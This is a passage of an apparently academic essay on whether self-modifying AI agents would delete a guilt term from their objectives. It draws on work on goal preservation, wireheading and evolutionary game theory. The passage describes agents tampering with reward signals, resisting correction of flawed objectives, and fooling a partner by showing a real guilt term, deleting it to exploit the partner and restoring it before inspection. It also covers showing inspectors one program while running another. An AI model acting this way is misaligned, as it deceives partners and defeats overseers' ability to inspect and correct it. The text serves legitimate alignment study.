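where u is its present utility function, δ is a discount factor below 1, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories that the edited agent would produce. The other two kinds of agent get part of this calculation wrong. The last column below applies each method to the guilt example, assuming that deletion is the only edit available.

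| Kind of agent | Objective that scores the future | Agent assumed to act in the future | Value of keeping and deleting the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The edited one | Present or edited | 1 and 2 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 1 and 1 |
| Realistic | The present one | Edited | 1 and 0.9 |

A hedonistic agent that could edit its utility function freely would do more than delete its guilt. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to make the function assign the highest utility to every possible future. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that makes its utility function always return 1. From then on, it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the function back, though it might instead become indifferent to being shut down.

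An ignorant agent does not consider how editing its objective would change its behavior. It expects to keep cooperating after any edit, so every edit looks harmless to it, including deleting the guilt term. It may therefore delete the term by accident.

The theorem in favour of Omohundro shows that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its own value function, every later version will also act optimally by the original objective, at least in situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

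### What the theorem protects

The theorem protects the agent's conduct, but not necessarily its guilt. A realistic agent may make any edit that does no harm as judged by its original objective. If an institution reliably fined defectors 3 points, the agent would cooperate even without guilt. If it were also certain that the fine would last, it would have no reason to keep the guilt term in its objective.

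The theorem also doesn't cover situations that the agent will never reach if it follows its plan. A version of the agent that always cooperates could lose the disposition to make amends after defecting, and the theorem would still hold. In people, guilt has much of its effect in such situations, after someone has done what they meant not to do.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's edits do not affect what it observes. This assumption matters more for cooperation because it excludes partners that notice a deletion and respond to it. Their response could be a reason to keep the guilt term, as in the earlier example, or to remove it. Suppose a rival offers the agent a one-time reward of 3 points for deleting its guilt. Under the agent's current objective, each later defection scores only 0.1 points less than cooperating would. Ignoring discounting, the agent should accept if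 fewer than 30 rounds remain.

Goal preservation also has a drawback for the designer. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified objective. If its guilt term penalised harmless acts, or missed harmful ones, the agent would have as much reason to defend that term as a good one. However, they show that a designer doesn't need to penalise self-modification itself. A blanket penalty would also discourage useful edits, such as making the agent's code run faster without changing its behaviour.

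### Acts, signals and payments

An agent can escape guilt without changing its objective if the objective penalises an internal guilt signal rather than defection itself. Suppose one agent's objective subtracts 1.1 whenever it defects, and another's subtracts 1.1 whenever its guilt signal is on. The two agents behave identically as long as the signal works. If they can disconnect it, the second agent can defect and score 2 under its original objective. The guilt counter in the 2017 model would have this weakness if an agent's objective penalised a high count, because the agent could reset the counter.

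Everitt and colleagues class this as wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its evidence or reward but leaves its utility function alone. Their theorem does not rule this out: a realistic chess agent would refuse to rewrite its objective, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who has won. Standard reinforcement learning is vulnerable because the reward is a number that reaches the agent from outside, and an agent whose goal is to receive high numbers has a reason to block low ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore see an advantage in utility functions that refer directly to the agent's actions. The designer must then define the wrongful act, as with any fixed penalty.

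Deleting the term before a defection changes what the agent will do. After a defection, the agent already has its 2 points and cannot undo the act. If its objective counts the defection itself as a loss, deleting the term then does not reduce the loss as measured by that objective, because the defection remains in the history that the objective scores.

In the evolutionary models, however, a guilty agent gives up points. An agent might value only the points it earns but have a routine that makes it give up 1.1 points after defecting. Once it has defected, it can keep those points by deleting the routine. If the agent can foresee this, the routine doesn't deter it from defecting, because it expects to end up with 2 points instead of 0.9.

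A self-punishment routine can survive if it benefits the agent. In a ten-round match between two repairing agents, one that deleted the routine would lose the nine rounds of cooperation that follow the self-punishment, provided that its partner was watching. It would lose nothing by deleting the routine after the last round, or with a partner that cannot see the self-punishment. An agent whose objective includes the victim's recovery has more reason to keep its repair routine, because it still wants the repair to happen after a defection.

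### Which of these agents training produces

The conditions for goal preservation are demanding. The agent must have a definite objective, foresee how an edit will change its conduct, and judge that conduct by its current objective. Everitt and colleagues treat perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent agents may approach, and assume the agent already knows the effect of every edit.

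An ordinary Q-learner, by contrast, can learn to delete its guilt term. Suppose one of its actions does this, and trying it while exploring raises the learner's reward from 1 to 2 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of 1 is worth 10 in total and a steady reward of 2 is worth 20, so the learner comes to score deletion above carrying on as before. It makes the same choice as the hedonistic agent, but without planning. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that agents built to optimise reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

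An agent can delete its self-punishment only if it can reach the code that calculates its reward. In most training that code runs elsewhere, and an agent that never tries deleting the penalty doesn't learn what deletion does. An agent that has avoided defecting throughout training may therefore have learned to avoid either defection itself or the penalty for it. Its record looks the same in either case until it can switch the penalty off.

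Many systems no longer receive any reward after training. The penalty has already shaped the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so deleting it from the training program would not change how the finished model acts. To stop punishing itself, the model would have to alter its weights, instructions or notes, and any of the four evaluators could then decide which changes last. The model might judge a proposed change by its current values, or it might keep whatever scores best, as Muse Spark did. If the evaluator is instead the company that owns the model, and it keeps whichever version earns the most, the model's attachment to its guilt term makes no difference.

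### Conscience that others can see

Economists have studied selection on earnings in detail, using models where preferences evolve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Agents choose rationally according to their preferences, but their material earnings determine which preferences spread. In Güth and Yaari's model, players knew each other's preferences, and a willingness to reciprocate could survive selection even though acting on it reduced a player's earnings. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used the same method to explain why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. Agents with an incentive to retaliate can still be more successful overall.

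*Trust in the Shadow of the Courts* (Brennan, Güth and Kliemt, 1997) describes a version with something very like guilt. A first player decides whether to trust a second. If the first player doesn't, both earn s. If the first player does, the second can either share, so that both earn r, or exploit the first player, taking 1 and leaving nothing. A "conscience parameter" m lowers the second player's satisfaction from exploiting but, unlike γ, has no effect on earnings.

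Take s = 0.3 and r = 0.6. A conscience stops the second player from exploiting if m is above 0.4. What happens next depends on what the first player can see:

- If consciences are visible, first players trust only those who have one. Conscientious second players earn 0.6 and the others 0.3, so conscience spreads to everyone.
- If consciences are hidden, first players trust everyone as long as more than half of the population is conscientious. Exploiters then earn 1 and the conscientious 0.6, so conscience declines until it reaches one half. Below that level nobody trusts anyone, except by mistake. Exploiters profit from the mistakes, and conscience eventually dies out.
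- If first players can pay for a check, conscience can survive in part of the population. With a perfectly accurate check that costs 0.06, checking is worthwhile when between 20% and 80% of players are conscientious. From any starting point above 20%, the population settles at 80%. From below 20%, conscience disappears.

Some exploiters remain in the last case because checking stops being worthwhile when nearly everyone is honest. An agent that deleted its guilt could do well in such a population if few others had done the same.

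In that model, players choose whether to give up some payoff to make a check. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) let the ability to check evolve as well, and the population no longer settles. With the payoffs above, once more than half of the players are conscientious, conscience keeps spreading only while more than about 57% of players can check. But checking lowers a player's payoff, so when most partners are trustworthy, players who trust blindly do better. Checking becomes rarer, exploiters return, and the population circles around a mixed state. Social guilt goes through a similar cycle in the 2025 model.

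Outside sanctions do not necessarily preserve conscience either. Brennan and colleagues added courts whose judges came from the same population as the traders. The courts could make unscrupulous traders behave as if they were trustworthy, but when players made occasional mistakes, the courts only slowed the spread of unscrupulous traders. Paying judges a fixed income removed the advantage these mistakes gave unscrupulous traders. Even then, introducing courts where trust was low could help drive out trustworthy traders.

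### How much visibility is enough

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) asked how visibility affects selection in two-player games more generally, with partners matched at random. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma used here means cooperation. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and every strict Nash equilibrium (one where each player would lose by switching alone) is stable. Mutual defection is strict, so it is stable in this case.

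For outcomes in which players don't randomise, these conclusions mostly hold when players can observe almost everything or almost nothing. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences.

The donation game shows how this can happen. Suppose each player has a probability p of learning its partner's type. A few newcomers enter a population of defectors and cooperate only when they recognise each other. A newcomer never helps a defector, so it earns 0 against one, just as another defector would. When two newcomers meet, each helps the other with probability p, so each earns p(b − c) on average. Newcomers therefore earn more on average than defectors, however small p is.

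Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, added that the signal must be informative as well as available. If it reveals almost nothing about a partner's preferences, every strict equilibrium remains stable however often players receive it. A population of defecting artificial agents would remain stable if its members constantly received nearly uninformative impressions of each other, but even a rare inspection could upset it if that inspection fully revealed an agent's objective.

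### Agents that meet their own kind

Prosocial preferences can also survive without being visible if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. An agent with this mixture, whom they call Homo moralis, has the utility

u = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where π(x, y) is what strategy x earns against strategy y, and κ is the agent's degree of morality. The second part is what the agent would earn if its partner did the same as it does. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it.

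The stable value of κ equals σ, the index of assortativity. When a new type is very rare, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another. In the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) state that an agent with κ = σ is stable against every type that would behave differently, if it has only one best reply to the strategy its own kind uses. They also state that any type that settles on a single strategy the κ = σ agent would not choose is unstable, if newcomers committed to any given strategy can appear.

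In the donation game, the moral part of the utility adds κb to the value of cooperating, so the agent cooperates when κb > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the stable agent cooperates if σ is above one half. A degree of morality of 0.55 has the same effect on its choice as a guilt cost of 1.1. But selection acts only on what the agent does, so any guilt cost above 1 would survive equally well.

The same condition applies to deleting guilt. If a share σ of the agent's partners have made the same deletion and the rest still cooperate, a guiltless agent expects 2(1 − σ) points. When σ is above one half, this is less than the 1 point it would get in a population that kept its guilt. If a company runs many copies of a model and updates them together, σ is close to 1 when the copies deal with each other, and deleting their guilt would leave them all with 0 points. When they deal with another company's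 agents, σ may be close to 0. How agents were matched mattered in a similar way for the reward terms that Wang and colleagues evolved.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, accept the theorem but dispute the suggestion that moral agents would defeat altruists, who put some weight on their partner's earnings. They found that if a game has no equilibrium of the kind the definition of stability considers, the moral agent counts as stable without any comparison of earnings. They tried two ways of fixing this by letting agents randomise. In one, altruists could invade whenever the two types behaved differently, and in the other, the two types behaved almost identically. The dispute doesn't affect the donation game, where an altruist who gives its partner's earnings a weight of κ also cooperates when κb > c.

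### A conscience that its owner can switch off

In his 1987 paper *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, Robert Frank argued that a selfish person might well want a conscience, as long as others could recognise it. Many profitable arrangements depend on trusting somebody who could cheat without being caught. A person who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer partner, and can gain more from being trusted than they lose by passing up chances to cheat. On this account, guilt is a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by attaching a penalty to breaking it.

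Yvain's LessWrong essay *Guilt* illustrates the idea with a lawyer who has a small angel on his shoulder that shocks him with a cattle prod whenever he does wrong. Clients flock to him because they can see that swindling them would hurt him more than it helped him. A rival glues a plastic angel to her own shoulder and does just as well, until the first lawyer overcharges a client and whips himself in public. She could whip herself too, but then swindling clients would no longer be worthwhile for her.

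The lawyer's angel is useful to him only because he cannot get rid of it. A commitment that an agent can remove unseen is not credible, however strong it is while it lasts. In the trust game above, an editable agent could show a real guilt term, win the first player's trust, delete the term, take 1 point instead of 0.6, and restore the term before anyone looked again.

Frank's theory can still apply to editable agents that judge edits by their present objective. If such an agent has a conscience parameter of 0.5, exploiting its partner scores 0.5 and sharing scores 0.6, so it has no reason to remove the conscience. An agent that maximises later reward would remove it, because exploiting would then score 1, which is more than the 0.6 from sharing. The partner therefore needs to know how the agent evaluates changes to itself as well as its current objective. As Güth and Kliemt (2004) note,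 even a strong conscience helps cooperation only if the first mover can know about it.

Commitment is most valuable in games where players move in sequence. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that researchers can learn more about morality from such games, including the trust game, than from asking why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the partner's move doesn't depend on what it expects from the agent, a commitment changes only the agent's own conduct. This is why the agent in the original example does better without guilt when the deletion is hidden and the partner cooperates regardless.

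### Readable source code

One advantage of software over a human conscience is that a partner may be able to read it. A program can be written to cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 1 point each. If one copy's code is changed, the other defects, and the altered program can earn no more than 0. This works in a single round, without reputation or outside sanctions. It also works without guilt, because the partner only needs to see a reliable rule for cooperating.

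The remedy works only if the partner reads the code that will actually make the decision. An agent could display one program and run another, or change its code between the inspection and the move. To prevent this, a third party could run both agents on machines that neither agent controls and block edits until both have finished.

Neural networks present a further difficulty because their weights contain no line such as "subtract 1.1 for defecting". Someone with all the weights may still be unable to predict the model's behavior. A partner could instead check a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint would show that this is the same model that cooperated in the past, even if nobody understands why it did. However, past cooperation doesn't prove that the model will resist a larger temptation than any it has met. The check would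 also have to cover the agent's instructions and notes, since an agent can change its behavior by editing these, even if its weights stay the same.

The agent's owner must also be committed, because the owner could replace a trustworthy model after the inspection. Güth and Kliemt, in *Rational Choice Modeling of Sustainable Corporate Social Responsibility*, treat companies as actors that can bind themselves in a way that resembles having a conscience. As with people, they require that others be able to detect the commitment with enough certainty and at a low enough cost.

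### Sharing rewards in place of guilt

Deleting guilt and declining to adopt it are closely related choices. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object to intrinsic rewards, which would include a guilt term, because such rewards "may not be rational to adopt". They can make learners cooperate, but a self-interested agent that belongs to someone else has no obvious reason to accept them. In the first example, an agent that adopted guilt would earn 1 instead of 2 if its partner cooperated regardless. It would gain only if its partner's cooperation depended on the guilt, and would then earn 1 instead of 0.

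Willis and colleagues propose reward transfer as an alternative. Before the game, agents agree to pass on fixed shares of whatever they earn. Suppose that each of two players keeps a share k and gives the rest to the other. In the donation game, helping then costs a player kc and returns (1 − k)b through its share of the partner's earnings. Cooperating is the better move, whatever the partner does, when

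k < b / (b + c)

With b = 2 and c = 1, each player has to give away more than a third of its earnings. If each keeps 60%, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0.2 |
| Defect | 0.8 | 0 |

Two cooperators still earn 1 each, because their transfers cancel out. Selfish players would agree to the transfers for the same reason they would accept the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. But because the transfers apply to all earnings, nobody has to define or detect a wrongful act, as they would with guilt, fixed penalties or those contracts. The agreement also works for strangers who meet only once.

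Cooperation can be harder to achieve in larger groups. Willis and colleagues found that the share of rewards agents must give away depends on how the players affect one another and on who can transfer rewards to whom. In some games this share doesn't grow with the number of players, but in others agents must give away almost everything they earn.

An agent that could delete its guilt might also try to break its promise to share. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce the agreement, but they suggest legal contracts, and reputation where it is strong enough, as possibilities. Such an agreement has an advantage over guilt because it can be enforced from outside the agent. If a bank or a platform divides the earnings before they reach either player, an agent cannot cancel the transfer by editing itself. But reward transfer would not control a hedonistic agent that had already set its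 utility to the maximum, because it would no longer care how much it earned.
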